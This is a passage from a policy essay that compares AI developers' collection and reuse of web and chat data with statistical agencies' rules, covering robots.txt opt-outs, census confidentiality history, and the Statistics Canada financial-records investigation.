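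Ignoring robots.txt is common across the industry. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, advises site owners that the file works for training and search crawlers, but that most user-triggered fetchers ignore it and will stop only if the server refuses their requests. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining robots.txt*, reports that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe ignored the file. Nakashima (2026), in *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, reports that bots also ignored it at a local news organisation in California, which then began blocking them.

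A large developer's named training crawler will probably obey robots.txt, but its other programs may not. Nobody can say much about crawlers that don't identify themselves. The statistical agencies' rules are also promises, and nobody seems to have tested their crawlers in the same way. But the agencies have less reason to break the rules, and a national office caught doing so would have to answer to its government.

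### One signal for all AI training

Website owners who want to keep their content out of AI training have had to list every crawler by name and keep the list current, and they can't list a new crawler they haven't heard of. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a monitoring page from the news industry's standards body, finds that 41.3% of the sites it checks block Common Crawl's crawler and 38.5% block Bytespider.

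The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the problem almost two years ago. Its first task was to define the uses that an owner might refuse. Keller and Thomson (2026) edit the current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*. According to Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, the group is close to agreement on what "AI training" means, has provisionally settled the definition of "search" after more heated debate, and is still arguing over what to call the use of pages while a model is answering.

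On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft that would let website owners refuse AI training in robots.txt. Each group of rules in that file normally starts with the name of the crawler it applies to. Kelley's draft replaces the crawler's name with the name of a use, AI training. The paths underneath work as usual, so a company could refuse training on its whole site except for the press kit. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will start honouring the rule on 1 February 2027, Google aims for early 2027, and Anthropic has begun building support without giving a date. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises support "in the coming months" and says it will keep its existing crawler controls.

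The draft has no official standing at the IETF, where anyone may submit a draft. Cooper thinks this may not matter, because a signal that the four largest providers obey can become the standard in practice. Meta has not committed to it.

Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, objects to the draft, reading it as permitting training unless the owner opts out. Statistical offices also begin scraping if nobody objects, but they must first write to the owners of heavily scraped sites, whereas an owner who has never heard of the new signal gets no letter about it. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, called the signal "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid data from third-party scrapers or from Common Crawl. The Finnish rule on suppliers closes this gap.

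Website owners also have to object before training happens because, as Fox reminds them, blocking affects only future training. A statistical office, by contrast, can delete a scraped table before publishing its next figure.

### The objection from scale

Cost alone doesn't rule out writing to the owner of every site in a web crawl. No developer has published an estimate of what this would cost, so the following one rests on assumptions. If finding an address and sending a notice takes one minute per domain, ten million domains would take about 167,000 hours, or a hundred people working for a year. At $100,000 a person, that is $10 million, and a crawl several times larger would cost several times more. This is a small amount compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors.

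Writing to every website owner is impractical because there would be too many replies to read. If one owner in a hundred answered, every ten million letters would produce 100,000 replies. Many domains also have no working contact address, and most of the letters would look like spam. A rule that treats silence as no objection isn't justified when hardly anybody has read the letter.

The European rule requires agencies to write to a website's owner only if their crawler regularly takes a substantial amount of data or puts a significant load on the server. A public notice covers the rest. Crawler traffic varies widely between sites. ScalePost's billion requests, spread over 50 or so publisher properties for 30 days, average as many as 650,000 a day for each property, or seven or eight every second. The total includes search and user-triggered crawlers as well as those that collect training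 data, and some properties surely get much more than others. Even so, a statistical office that put such a load on a website would have to write to its owner. At the 36 Duke sites, GPTBot made less than one visit per site per day. For sites like these, the agencies would consider a notice on their own website enough, and developers already publish pages about their crawlers.

Writing only to the heaviest contributors would cost a developer little. If it spent an hour, including correspondence, on each of the 10,000 sites from which it takes the most data, six people could do the work in a year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of a training corpus those sites would account for. Researchers could measure this share for an open corpus such as FineWeb, which keeps the address of every document, and a developer could easily measure it for its own.

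Owners with strong views seem to be concentrated among the sites that would receive letters. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers in robots.txt went from almost nothing to covering more than 5% of the tokens in several large training corpora, according to *terms.txt* (2026). For the most actively maintained domains, the share was more than a quarter. The people who maintain these sites would probably read a letter.

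Checking every site's terms and conditions takes more work. The Finnish office does it before scraping, but the European guidelines excuse an office where it isn't feasible. Developers can do it more easily than the agencies could in 2022, because a language model can read the terms and report whether they forbid scraping. The AI Act requires providers to use state-of-the-art technology to find reservations of rights, and it would be odd for a company that sells such technology to claim that it can't read them. The terms are also getting more specific. Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers versus bots*, reports that Candr Media, the owner of Trusted Reviews, was among the first publishers to state in its terms that bots may use the site for search only.

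### When the crawler's owner competes with the site

A booking platform that lets Insee's crawler in loses a little server capacity but can expect no rival product from Insee. The agencies' rules depend on this lack of competition more than the agencies admit. Because website owners have little to lose, the agencies can reasonably treat an unanswered letter as consent. The lack of competition also explains how Statistics Finland can decide that a ban on commercial scraping doesn't apply to it, while an AI developer that reads the same clause has to stay out.

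American contract law makes a similar distinction. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Web Scraping for Research* that a site suing a scraper for breach of its terms must show a valid agreement, a breach and resulting harm. Courts have become reluctant to find an agreement when a visitor merely used a site with terms linked somewhere on the page. To show harm, platforms usually claim unfair competition, which is a weaker argument when the scraper isn't a business. One court found that a non-profit had not harmed a platform by collecting public posts for its advocacy work. Brown and colleagues are writing for researchers, but the same reasoning would help a statistical office more than an AI developer.

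An AI company's answer can replace a visit to the page it draws on, so publishers who earn their income from visits have reason to refuse access or ask for money. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only those they have approved. This reverses the agencies' presumption that an owner who says nothing has consented. Other owners want AI crawlers to visit. *terms.txt* cites an analysis in which GPTBot was both the AI crawler that sites most often disallowed by name and the one they most often explicitly allowed. If an AI company wrote to owners, some would agree and others would refuse, and some would want to negotiate a licence. The European guidelines include a similar step, in which the agency offers an API or a file transfer, but the agency does so to reduce the burden, whereas a publisher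 would expect to be paid.

Refusing AI training is hardest where the same company also runs the search engine that sends readers to the site. More than a third of the crawler requests covered in *terms.txt* came from bots that serve several uses, so a rule aimed at training can also remove a site from search. Fox gives the example of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large share of websites. Choosing to block AI training there also stops the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, so an owner who wants to stay visible has to pick a milder setting called "Disallow". Kelley's signal avoids this problem because it doesn't affect search. Cooper finds it notable that the draft has no matching signal for search, since two of its backers run almost the entire web search market and, in Cooper's view, could have offered a simple way to allow search while refusing training.

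The United Kingdom dealt with this through competition law. When the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consultation on how much control sites should have over Google's AI search features, Google replied in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it had long offered such controls and that the subject was complex. PPC Land reports that by June 2026 the CMA had imposed a binding requirement and Google was testing a switch that lets owners keep their pages out of those features. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google describes the change as a response to feedback from publishers and talks with regulators. The EU code only encourages signatories that run a search engine to make sure that refusing AI training doesn't directly harm a site's place in the search results.

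## Limiting what the data may be used for

Website owners who let a crawler in, like people who answer a survey, have to trust whoever collects their data about how it will be used. Statistical offices usually promise to use the data "for statistical purposes only". *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"*, by five current and former US Census Bureau employees led by Michael Hawes, traces that phrase through a century of American law. The limit failed more than once, for reasons that are fairly clear from the record.

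### How the promise became law

In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with taxes, army service, immigration or law enforcement, and that nobody could be harmed by answering it. Officials still used census records in draft-evasion and deportation cases over the next two decades. The Census Bureau also drew up lists showing who could read and write, for state and local literacy campaigns.

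The Census Act of 1929 turned the promise into law. It allowed the answers to be used only for the statistical purposes for which people had supplied them, and let only sworn employees see individual returns. In 1930 the Women's Bureau, another federal agency, asked for identifiable records, and the attorney general ruled that the law forbade handing them over. Law enforcement agencies that asked later were also refused.

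The limit failed to protect Japanese Americans in 1942. Early that year the Census Bureau lent the war agencies a statistician, who produced counts of Japanese Americans in California by neighbourhood and city block. The agencies used these to decide where to concentrate the round-ups for internment. The counts apparently contained no names, so they may well have complied with the 1929 Act. Congress then passed the Second War Powers Act, which removed the confidentiality of census records. The bureau went on to give the Secret Service a list of the Japanese Americans living in and around Washington, with their addresses, occupations and citizenship.

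The bureau could hand over the list only because Congress had changed the law. It could produce the block counts without a change in the law, because a rule that protects individuals does little to protect a group that the government wants to find.

Congress restored confidentiality after the war and wrote it into the census code in 1954, though the bureau's director kept some discretion to release records until 1976. In 1977 a federal commission on privacy called the underlying idea "functional separation," which meant keeping the use of a person's information for research or statistics separate from its use in any decision about that person.

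No statute defined a statistical purpose until 2002. The definition covers describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying their members. Using identifiable data for administrative, regulatory or law enforcement decisions that affect a particular respondent's "rights, privileges, or benefits" is nonstatistical. An employee who wrongly releases protected records risks up to five years in prison.

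West Germany's constitutional court arrived at the same separation in December 1983, when it struck down parts of a census law that would have let local authorities correct their population registers with census answers. The judges accepted that nobody can name every use of a statistic in advance, since statistics are meant to serve many tasks. They therefore allowed collection without a narrow purpose, but required strict secrecy, early removal of identifying details, and a separation between the statisticians and the rest of the administration.

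Few respondents seem to understand any of this from the phrase alone. In interviews that tested wording for the 2010 US census, people who knew what statistics were did not necessarily connect them with confidentiality. Many who read the assurance still expected the bureau to share their answers with other agencies. Hawes and colleagues also cite research in which stronger assurances made people more suspicious. OPB (2025) reports that 28% of people surveyed in 2018 were very or extremely concerned that the bureau would not keep their 2020 census answers confidential.

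Hawes and colleagues think the statutory definition leaves out things that statisticians take for granted. Their longer version also requires accurate, relevant and objective statistics that benefit the public, and openness about their limits. Agencies would avoid, where reasonably practicable, work intended to harm groups or to serve "purely private, parochial, or partisan objectives". The wartime block counts would have failed this test. They suggest that the definition may suit private organisations with similar missions. A frontier developer would struggle to meet it, however, because it trains models mainly to sell them.

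### Pressure on the limit in 2025 and 2026

Individual census answers have the strongest legal protection. The Justice Department concluded in *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010) that the 2001 anti-terrorism law did not require the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, to give protected records to police or security agencies. In *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996*, it reached the same conclusion about a 1996 law on sharing people's immigration status. Such opinions are easier to reverse than statutes. The Justice Department (2026) announced in September that it had withdrawn a 1998 opinion about which state agencies must report to immigration authorities, and it now reads that duty much more broadly.

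Records not restricted to statistical use have been more exposed. The administration planned to pass taxpayers' data to immigration enforcement until a federal appeals court ruled against it in September 2026. The court found that the scheme "indisputably contravenes" federal privacy law, according to *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), a press release from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, whose side won.

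Voter rolls have even less protection. The Justice Department's *Authority to Obtain and Share Statewide Voter Roll Data* (2026) concludes that the department can collect the states' lists and share them with the Department of Homeland Security. OPB's *As DOJ prepares to share state voter data with DHS* (2026) describes a hearing at which a judge asked whether immigration officers might use the lists to arrest people at home. The government's lawyer said no, then conceded that his division "cannot promise what any other agency will or will not do". He later told the court that the data were not for immigration purposes. Yet Homeland Security refers voters to immigration investigators when its checking system flags them as possible noncitizens.

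The Census Bureau's own *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election, A Beginning Analysis*, published on 18 August 2026, is the hardest case for the statistical limit. Its unnamed authors linked a commercial file of people who had voted in 2020 to immigration, visa, taxpayer-number and Social Security records. Software replaced each identity with an anonymous key, and the team reports that it saw no names. The team counted anyone who appeared in a noncitizen source as a noncitizen unless another record showed that they were a citizen by the time they voted. The analysis classed over 128 million voter records as citizens' and over 24,000 as noncitizens'. It rounds the totals for each state and hides any count below 15.

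This is a statistic in form, since it describes a group and identifies nobody, and the bureau cites a 1902 law on crime statistics as its authority. The American Statistical Association (2026) nevertheless called it work for "non-statistical purposes" and asked the bureau to renounce it. Richer (2026), in *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*, writes that the bureau had never before investigated alleged voting crimes. The Oversight Democrats (2026), the president's opponents in Congress, argue that the law permits questions about crime only in the census held every ten years.

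NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau acquired the voter file under a 2024 contract to improve its surveys and census fieldwork. The president of Data-Clear, which supplied the file, found nothing about noncitizen voting in the 2024 documents. A bureau employee told NPR that career staff had not done the analysis, and that the team included people affiliated with a think tank started by officials from Trump's first administration.

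The count is sensitive to small matching errors. The file had no Social Security numbers, so the software had to match people on details such as name and date of birth. If one match in about 5,300 wrongly tied a citizen's vote to a noncitizen's record, those errors alone would produce the whole 24,000. A statistic about suspected offences also encourages requests for the data behind it. Georgia's secretary of state then asked the bureau for the identifying information behind the 400 noncitizen voters it had counted there. Agreeing would breach functional separation, because the state wanted to investigate those people.

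Read literally, the 2002 definition may allow the report. The longer definition, published a month earlier, probably would not if the report's aim was partisan. But the agency's own leadership would have been responsible for applying either definition. Talking Points Memo's *Ex-Staffers Question Census Bureau Independence After Political Changes to Key Oversight Committee* describes political changes to the bureau committee that handles data privacy and stewardship.

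An agency needs independence to refuse nonstatistical tasks. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2025) advises agencies to resist them or, if they have to take one on, to put it in a separate office or ask the government to assign it elsewhere. If their independence is under serious threat, they should turn to Congress and professional associations. Staff who follow this advice take a risk. On 1 August 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics and said he believed its jobs figures were "rigged". Horrigan (2026), in *How Can We Improve Trust in Federal Economic Statistics?*, explains that the revisions behind the dispute were large but had ordinary causes, including firms that report their payrolls late.

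NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had also removed the ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, in a revision dated the day after the voting report. In November, political appointees pushed out the head of the American Community Survey, who had worked at the bureau for more than 35 years (Schneider, *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader*, 2026).

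Other governments have also pressured statisticians, mostly over their results. Argentina's government intervened in its price index in 2007, and by 2013 the International Monetary Fund had censured the country over its inflation data. In 2017 a Greek court gave the former head of the statistical office a suspended sentence for not putting corrected deficit figures to a vote of his board.

An AI developer that adopted the phrase "statistical purposes" without a statute behind it would be in roughly the same position as the American census in 1910. Any misuse would also be harder to detect, because nobody publishes how a developer uses its training data. Outsiders learned what the Census Bureau had done with the voter file because the bureau published its sources and the purchase had left a public record.

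### Whether a general-purpose model can have a purpose

The American statutes mainly prohibit certain uses. The European duty to state a purpose beforehand is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows at the time of collection whether customers will use it to write poems or to sort job applications. As a compromise, guidance on AI development from France's data protection authority, the CNIL, lets a developer define the purpose by the type of system and the capabilities it can foresee. Developers can fulfil this version of the duty, but a purpose such as "a language model that writes, translates and answers questions" rules out hardly any uses.

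AI developers may be able to limit what data is used for even if they don't know how their models will be used. Statistical offices don't know every use of their results either, since landlords, unions and pension funds all use the inflation rate for different purposes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognized this in its 1983 census ruling and regulated how the records are handled instead of listing the uses of the results.

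The GDPR takes a similar approach to statistics. Normally, an organisation that wants to reuse personal data without fresh consent must assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and the safeguards. An organisation reusing the data for statistics can skip this assessment if it follows Article 89, which requires safeguards such as collecting only the data the work needs and replacing names with codes where possible.

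Nothing in the rule reserves it for public bodies, so a developer might argue that training is statistics. A model does, after all, estimate the probabilities of words from a very large sample. The GDPR's preamble, however, describes statistical purposes in a way that creates two difficulties:

- **The result has to be aggregate data.** A model may fail this test, since the EU's data protection board does not treat every model as anonymous.
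- **Nobody may use the result, or the personal data, to support decisions about a particular person.** Banks, employers and doctors use general-purpose models for exactly such decisions. A developer that relied on the statistical rule would have to forbid this to all its customers, and would lose a good part of its market.

A statistical office loses nothing by accepting the second condition, because a bank can't learn anything about an individual applicant from an inflation rate. For a developer, a workable limit would have to cover the training records and leave most uses of the model to other laws.

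### Tax returns and chat logs

User conversations are the closest thing developers have to administrative data, because people supply them to get a service and the company later reuses them for training. Tax returns are reused in a similar way. US law sets out which items the tax authority may pass to the Census Bureau for statistics. Taxpayers can't refuse, and they learn about the transfer, if at all, from an official notice that hardly anyone reads.

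Developers give people more choice, though the default usually allows training. Before August 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they had opted in. It then asked users of its consumer products to decide, with the switch already set to allow training. It keeps the conversations of users who accept for up to five years and normally deletes the others within 30 days. By the end of 2025, OpenAI trained on consumer ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned this off. Google kept conversations with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default, and those that human reviewers had seen for up to three years. None of the three companies trained on business customers' data by default.

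Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford University read the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely.

| | Tax return reused for US statistics | Consumer chat reused for training |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits the reuse | Congress | The developer, in its terms, within privacy law |
| Can the person refuse? | No | Usually, by changing a setting |
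| Can the reused copy count against the person? | The law forbids it | Mostly a matter of the company's policy |
| Who can change the rule | Congress | The developer, with notice |
| What comes out | Published figures | A commercial model |
| Penalty for misuse | Prison or a fine for the employee | Regulators' fines and private lawsuits |

Legal protection can matter more than short retention. The US government keeps individual census returns for 72 years and then opens them to everyone, yet people have more reason to worry about a chat log kept for five years, because it has less legal protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the Census Bureau's address lists, which they wanted in order to challenge their census counts. OpenAI had no comparable protection when the New York Times and other publishers sued it over copyright. In May 2025 a judge ordered the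 company to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the court later made it give the publishers' side 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds.

### Barring decisions about the people in the data

A developer could promise that nobody will consult its training records to decide anything about a person who appears in them. This is functional separation as the 1977 commission described it, and the promise doesn't require anyone to foresee what the model will do.

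The tax example shows how to build it. The tax authority keeps its own copy of a return and may use it to prosecute, but the Census Bureau can't send its copy back. A developer could likewise keep a service copy of each conversation for running the account and detecting abuse. A training copy, without account details, would go to a separate store that only the staff who prepare training data could open. The company could still use the service copy to ban abusive users and to alert the police to a threat of violence, as OpenAI has said it may do in serious cases.

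The promise would be little burden for a developer using web text, since it has no need to look people up in its corpus. But it would rule out some tempting sales. A company that checks job applicants' backgrounds might pay to search a decade of archived forum posts, and a government might want to search them for its critics.

The promise covers the records but not the model. If a lender's model reproduces something it memorised about an applicant, information from the record still reaches the lending decision. A company's promise also cannot override a court order or a warrant. Only a legislature can give chat logs the protection that census answers have, and a legislature can take that protection away, as happened to census answers in 1942.

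Deleting data gives people some protection if the law changes. The Census Bureau could list Washington's Japanese Americans because it still had their names. If a developer removes names from the training copy and deletes the service copy once it no longer needs it, a future government has less to demand. Removing names doesn't fully anonymise conversations, though, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in enough detail for a reader to recognise them.

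### Barring movement between products

A stricter rule would allow data to be used only in the product for which people supplied them. The wording of the 1929 Act suggests such a rule, but statistical offices don't generally work that way. Much of the value of administrative data comes from linking records across programmes, and an agency moves them fairly freely as long as they are kept for statistical use. The voter file shows the drawback, since the bureau first used it to plan fieldwork and then to count suspected offenders, without the file leaving the bureau.

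The EU's Digital Markets Act already applies a version of this rule to the largest technology companies. Those that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers, such as Alphabet and Meta, need a user's consent before they combine personal data from different services. The German consumer organisation that tried to stop Meta's AI training in 2025 also relied on this rule. The court in Cologne took the provisional view that Meta was not combining data in the sense the rule covers, because it didn't link a particular person's activity across services, but noted that there was no case law on the point. On this reading, a company may put posts from two services into one training corpus as long as it doesn't build a joint profile of anyone.

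A ban on moving data would stop nearly all learning from conversations if it were applied literally to training. A developer trains its next model on today's chats and then builds many products on that model, so the data move by design. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to tie a model to the purposes of its training data would have much the same effect.

A narrower ban would cover only identifiable records. A company could still use a person's chats to help train a model, but not to choose that person's advertisements or set their insurance premium. Meta uses chats for advertising. In October 2025 it announced that, starting that December, people's conversations with its AI assistant would help select the content and advertisements they see, though not at first in the EU or the UK. The narrower ban would cost Meta revenue, while a developer that sells only subscriptions could accept it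 at little cost.

Regulators can enforce limits on data use after the fact, at least on a small scale. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. The company had to delete the face-recognition models as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A regulator would find it much harder to order the deletion of a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that other businesses depend on.

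## Showing that the data are needed: the Statistics Canada case

An organisation could obey every limit on how it uses personal data and still collect far more than its work requires. Canadians raised this objection in 2018, when they learned that Statistics Canada wanted their bank and credit records. Canadian law largely confines the agency to statistical use, but over a hundred people complained to the privacy commissioner, who oversees how federal bodies handle personal information. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statistics Canada* (2019) reports the results of the investigation that followed.

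### Two requests for financial records

Section 13 of Canada's Statistics Act obliges businesses and public bodies to give Statistics Canada access to records they maintain that would help it do its work. The wording largely dates from 1918. In 2018 the agency relied on this section for two projects.

The Credit Information Project was meant to measure household debt. Statistics Canada first asked TransUnion, one of Canada's two main credit bureaus, for 900 data elements, such as the number of mortgages a person has and the balance on each, but settled for about 600. TransUnion provided about 44 million records on about 24 million people, with credit histories going back to 2002. The records included names, addresses, dates of birth and social insurance numbers.

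Statistics Canada planned the Financial Transactions Project to measure household spending. Nine financial institutions would have supplied every transaction of 500,000 households, with the date, amount, payee and resulting balance. The agency would have chosen a different 500,000 households each year. It tried the method on employees who volunteered, then wrote to the institutions in October 2018, citing its power to "compel the disclosure" of records.

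The agency had practical reasons for both requests. When it tested a survey on household debt, people didn't have the figures or found them too much trouble to collect. It needed names to combine the accounts of everyone in a household, which the chief statistician told senators was the only way to work out the household's income and spending, according to the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce's *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2018).

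After linking the credit records to its other data, Statistics Canada replaced the names with artificial numbers and kept the key separately, accessible to only a few employees. It described the records as anonymised on receipt. The commissioner disagreed, since anyone with the key could identify people again. The agency gave no date for destroying the key because it wanted to link the records to more data later.

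### How the agency assessed itself

Statistics Canada had already assessed the credit project against the commissioner's test, which covers necessity, effectiveness, proportionality and alternatives. In a supplement to its general privacy assessment, Statistics Canada (2018) addressed each criterion in a few sentences and concluded that the project met all four.

On necessity, Statistics Canada wrote that the data would allow more detailed and comprehensive statistics, which it needed to fulfil its mandate. That mandate covers the "commercial, industrial, financial, social, economic and general activities" of Canadians, so by this reasoning almost any data about them would be necessary. On proportionality, the agency said it would delete names after using them. That safeguard doesn't show that better debt statistics justified collecting the credit histories of 24 million people.

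### What the commissioner found

On 26 October 2018 journalists reported the plan to collect bank records. Four days later, Global News (2018) revealed that the agency already had the credit data. Statistics Canada suspended both projects in November.

The commissioner found the collection of credit records lawful. TransUnion retrieved the records from a single database with the system it uses for ordinary requests, so it gave access to records it already maintained. The banks kept the requested data in separate databases, partly for security, and would have had to compile new files. The commissioner thought this would probably have exceeded section 13, but made no finding because the banks did not hand over any data.

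Canadian law required only that each project be "directly" related to the agency's work, not that it be necessary or proportionate. Government policy did call for necessity, and the commissioner found that neither project met that standard and advised the agency not to proceed with either as designed. Transparency was also inadequate. TransUnion put a note on each person's credit file, but people could see it only if they requested the file, and by then TransUnion had already handed over the data.

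Statistics Canada defended the projects with two arguments that an AI developer might also use. The first was that the collection was proportionate because the agency would publish only aggregates and keep the records confidential. The commissioner accepted that these safeguards count, but pointed out that if they were enough, there would be no limit on what the agency could collect. Confidentiality was also incomplete, because the law let the chief statistician release identifiable records that came from other organisations if those organisations agreed. The agency had done so seven times since 2010–11, for example to help provinces update their registers of births and deaths.

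The other argument was that the samples were small, since the bank project covered less than 3% of households a year. The commissioner replied that a sample that changes every year would eventually include virtually everyone, but at that rate it would take more than thirty years. The commissioner's objection to the level of detail is stronger. A complete list of a household's payments can reveal its illnesses, religion and politics, and the commissioner doubted that any public objective could justify collecting it line by line.

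Statistics Canada also never specified how accurate its figures had to be, which made it impossible to judge how many households it needed. For a percentage estimated from a simple random sample of *n* households, the margin of error is at most about 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). With 500,000 households that is 0.14 percentage points, and with 5,000 it is 1.4 points. Estimating a national percentage therefore doesn't require half a million households, but the large sample helps with small groups. A group that makes up 1% of households would have 5,000 members in the large sample but only 50 in the small one, where the margin is about 14 points. For a margin of two points in each group, an agency would need about 2,400 households per group. Average spending needs a different formula, because a few households spend far more than the rest, but the reasoning is the same.

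### Less intrusive ways to get the same figures

The commissioner's staff asked how other countries handled such data. The British and New Zealand statistical offices could legally compel companies to hand over information, but they had never tried to get personal data this way and had negotiated for aggregates instead. Statistics Portugal did the same with card payments, after realising in talks with the data's owner that access to individual records could be a major issue.

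Some of the other options the commissioner listed keep individual records away from the agency or ask people first:

- **Sending the algorithm to the data.** The agency's program runs on the company's computers, and only anonymous results come back.
- **Privacy-preserving computation.** Cryptographic and similar methods allow an analysis without revealing the data that go into it.
- **Paid panels.** People agree to share details of their finances in return for money.
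- **Combined sources.** Aggregates from company records supply the totals, and a survey covers what the records lack.

Hemmadi (2021) reports in *Ottawa adds credit- and debit-card data to economic monitoring amid pandemic* that Canada's finance department later obtained card-payment totals from Interac and Visa to follow the economy during COVID-19. Such totals show how spending changes, but not whether single parents are spending more than they earn. The political scientist Jean-Guy Prévost points out in Policy Options that having companies do the computation would interfere with linking bank records to surveys, as Statistics Canada intended to do. The agency had considered anonymised bank data and a larger spending survey, but rejected both as unable to fill the gaps.

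Statistics Canada may have been right about that for some of its figures. But it had not specified which figures it needed, so the commissioner could not tell whether aggregates would have been good enough.

This vagueness is more tempting for an agency that can demand records, because it does not have to persuade their owner. Since the Statistics Canada case, the EU has amended its statistics regulation to set conditions on such demands. Under the 2024 amendment, Eurostat and the national offices can request data from private companies if the data are strictly necessary for European statistics. The agency must also show that it has no other ready way to get them, or that reusing them would considerably reduce the burden on respondents. Under such a rule, Statistics Canada would have had to justify its request before it wrote to the banks.

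Developers can't compel anyone to hand over data. They have to pay for private data, which gives them some reason to ask whether they need it. Web pages cost them very little, so they have no such reason to be selective with personal information in a crawl.

### The redesign and the second review

Statistics Canada accepted all the recommendations and spent 2020 redesigning the projects. The commissioner's follow-up review, *Office of the Privacy Commissioner Compliance Monitoring of Statistics Canada's Financial Transactions* (2021), gives the new figures:

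| | Original plan | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Households in the bank project | 500,000 a year | 5,000 in a feasibility phase, then 130,000 |
| Variables in the bank project | 32 | 16 |
| Variables in the credit project | About 600 | 46 |

Each project would begin with a feasibility phase to test whether the method worked. The agency also set up an ethics secretariat and an outside advisory council, and opened a website explaining its use of personal data.

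The commissioner welcomed the progress but found that the plans fell short. The agency still intended to collect a year of line-by-line transactions from each household and the credit files of everybody in Canada who had one. It had cut the bank variables to three identifiers and 13 transaction fields but did not describe what the 13 contained. Neither plan covered how the collection might harm people.

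The main fault was that the goals were too general. Statistics Canada wrote that the bank data would help families, businesses and policymakers to make decisions, and that "understanding household spending makes decision making easier for Canadian businesses". This is true of nearly any economic statistic, so it can't be weighed against the intrusion. The agency described its method in much more detail than the result it wanted. The commissioner asked for precise goals, an analysis of possible harms, and evidence of effectiveness once the trials had produced some. He also wanted to see the plans again before either project entered its final phase.

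It isn't clear whether the trials ever ran, and there is no public sign that either project reached its final phase. *Navigating the Privacy Landscape* (2024), by two senior agency officials, Desrochers and Rancourt, discusses the affair at length without mentioning a restart. The agency's privacy report for 2022–23 still listed credit information among the records it may access by law, but its later requests have been more modest. In January 2025 Statistics Canada asked the national housing agency for data on insured mortgages, to learn more about household financial risk. It requested averages and totals for areas that share the first three characters of a postal code. These data cover only part of household debt, but they include no personal information.

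The agency has kept the test as an internal policy, and Statistics Canada (2026) reports applying its Necessity and Proportionality Framework to the collection of personal information. The Privacy Act's requirement, as the same report describes it, is unchanged since 2018. Information must relate directly to a program or activity, so the law still seems not to require that collecting it be necessary. Pressure to use other organisations' records is growing. After budget cuts, Statistics Canada's *Delivering trusted data through change* announced in 2026 that the agency would discontinue some surveys and rely more on administrative data.

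### Applying the four steps to a training corpus

The commissioner recommended that Statistics Canada assess each project in a fixed order:

1. **Define the goal.** The agency describes the public benefit it wants, precisely and with evidence. It can't simply restate its mandate or its method, and saving money is generally not enough.
2. **Describe the measure.** It explains which data it would collect and how these would achieve the goal, in words a non-specialist can follow.
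3. **Assess necessity.** It shows that the data are likely to work, gives a reason for each element, and checks whether a less intrusive method would do. Collecting data "just in case" fails. The standard is reasonable necessity, so the agency doesn't have to prove that no other method is conceivable.
4. **Assess proportionality.** It weighs the goal against the loss of privacy, taking into account how sensitive the data are, how many people they cover, what those people would expect and what other data they will be linked to.

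Each step depends on the one before. Nobody can judge whether less data would be enough without knowing what the data are for. A broad goal also makes a project look more important than it is, as Canada's Supreme Court has warned.

Suppose a developer can buy the archive of an online patient forum, with 20 million posts by 400,000 people, and wants to use it to build "a more capable model". This goal fails at the first step for the same reason as Statistics Canada's mandate. Almost any text might make a model slightly more capable, so the goal would justify every purchase and the developer would never have enough data.

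A narrower goal could pass, such as improving a model's ability to recognise when symptoms described in everyday language need emergency care. If the model now misses 12 of every 100 such cases in a test written by doctors, the developer might aim for it to miss no more than five. Meeting this goal would benefit the public, and the developer could measure whether it had done so.

With that goal, the developer can specify that it needs posts about how an illness began, but not usernames, private messages or arguments about insurance.

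At the necessity step, the developer has an advantage over Statistics Canada because it can test the data in a small experiment. It can train one small model with a sample of the posts and another without them, then give both the doctors' test. FineWeb's filters were chosen in much the same way. The developer can also try alternatives, such as published case reports or descriptions that it pays patients to write. If these reduce the misses to six in 100, the developer has to justify using the archive by the one remaining case in 100.

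Sending the algorithm to the data would protect patients less well here than in statistics. The developer could train on the forum's own servers and never hold a copy of the posts, but it would take away a model that might have memorised some of them, while a statistical agency takes away a table.

The whole archive would probably fail the last step. People posted about their illnesses to help other patients, and few would expect a company to buy what they wrote. Removing usernames wouldn't stop a relative from recognising someone with a rare disease. A selection of posts about urgent symptoms, from members who had agreed, might well pass.

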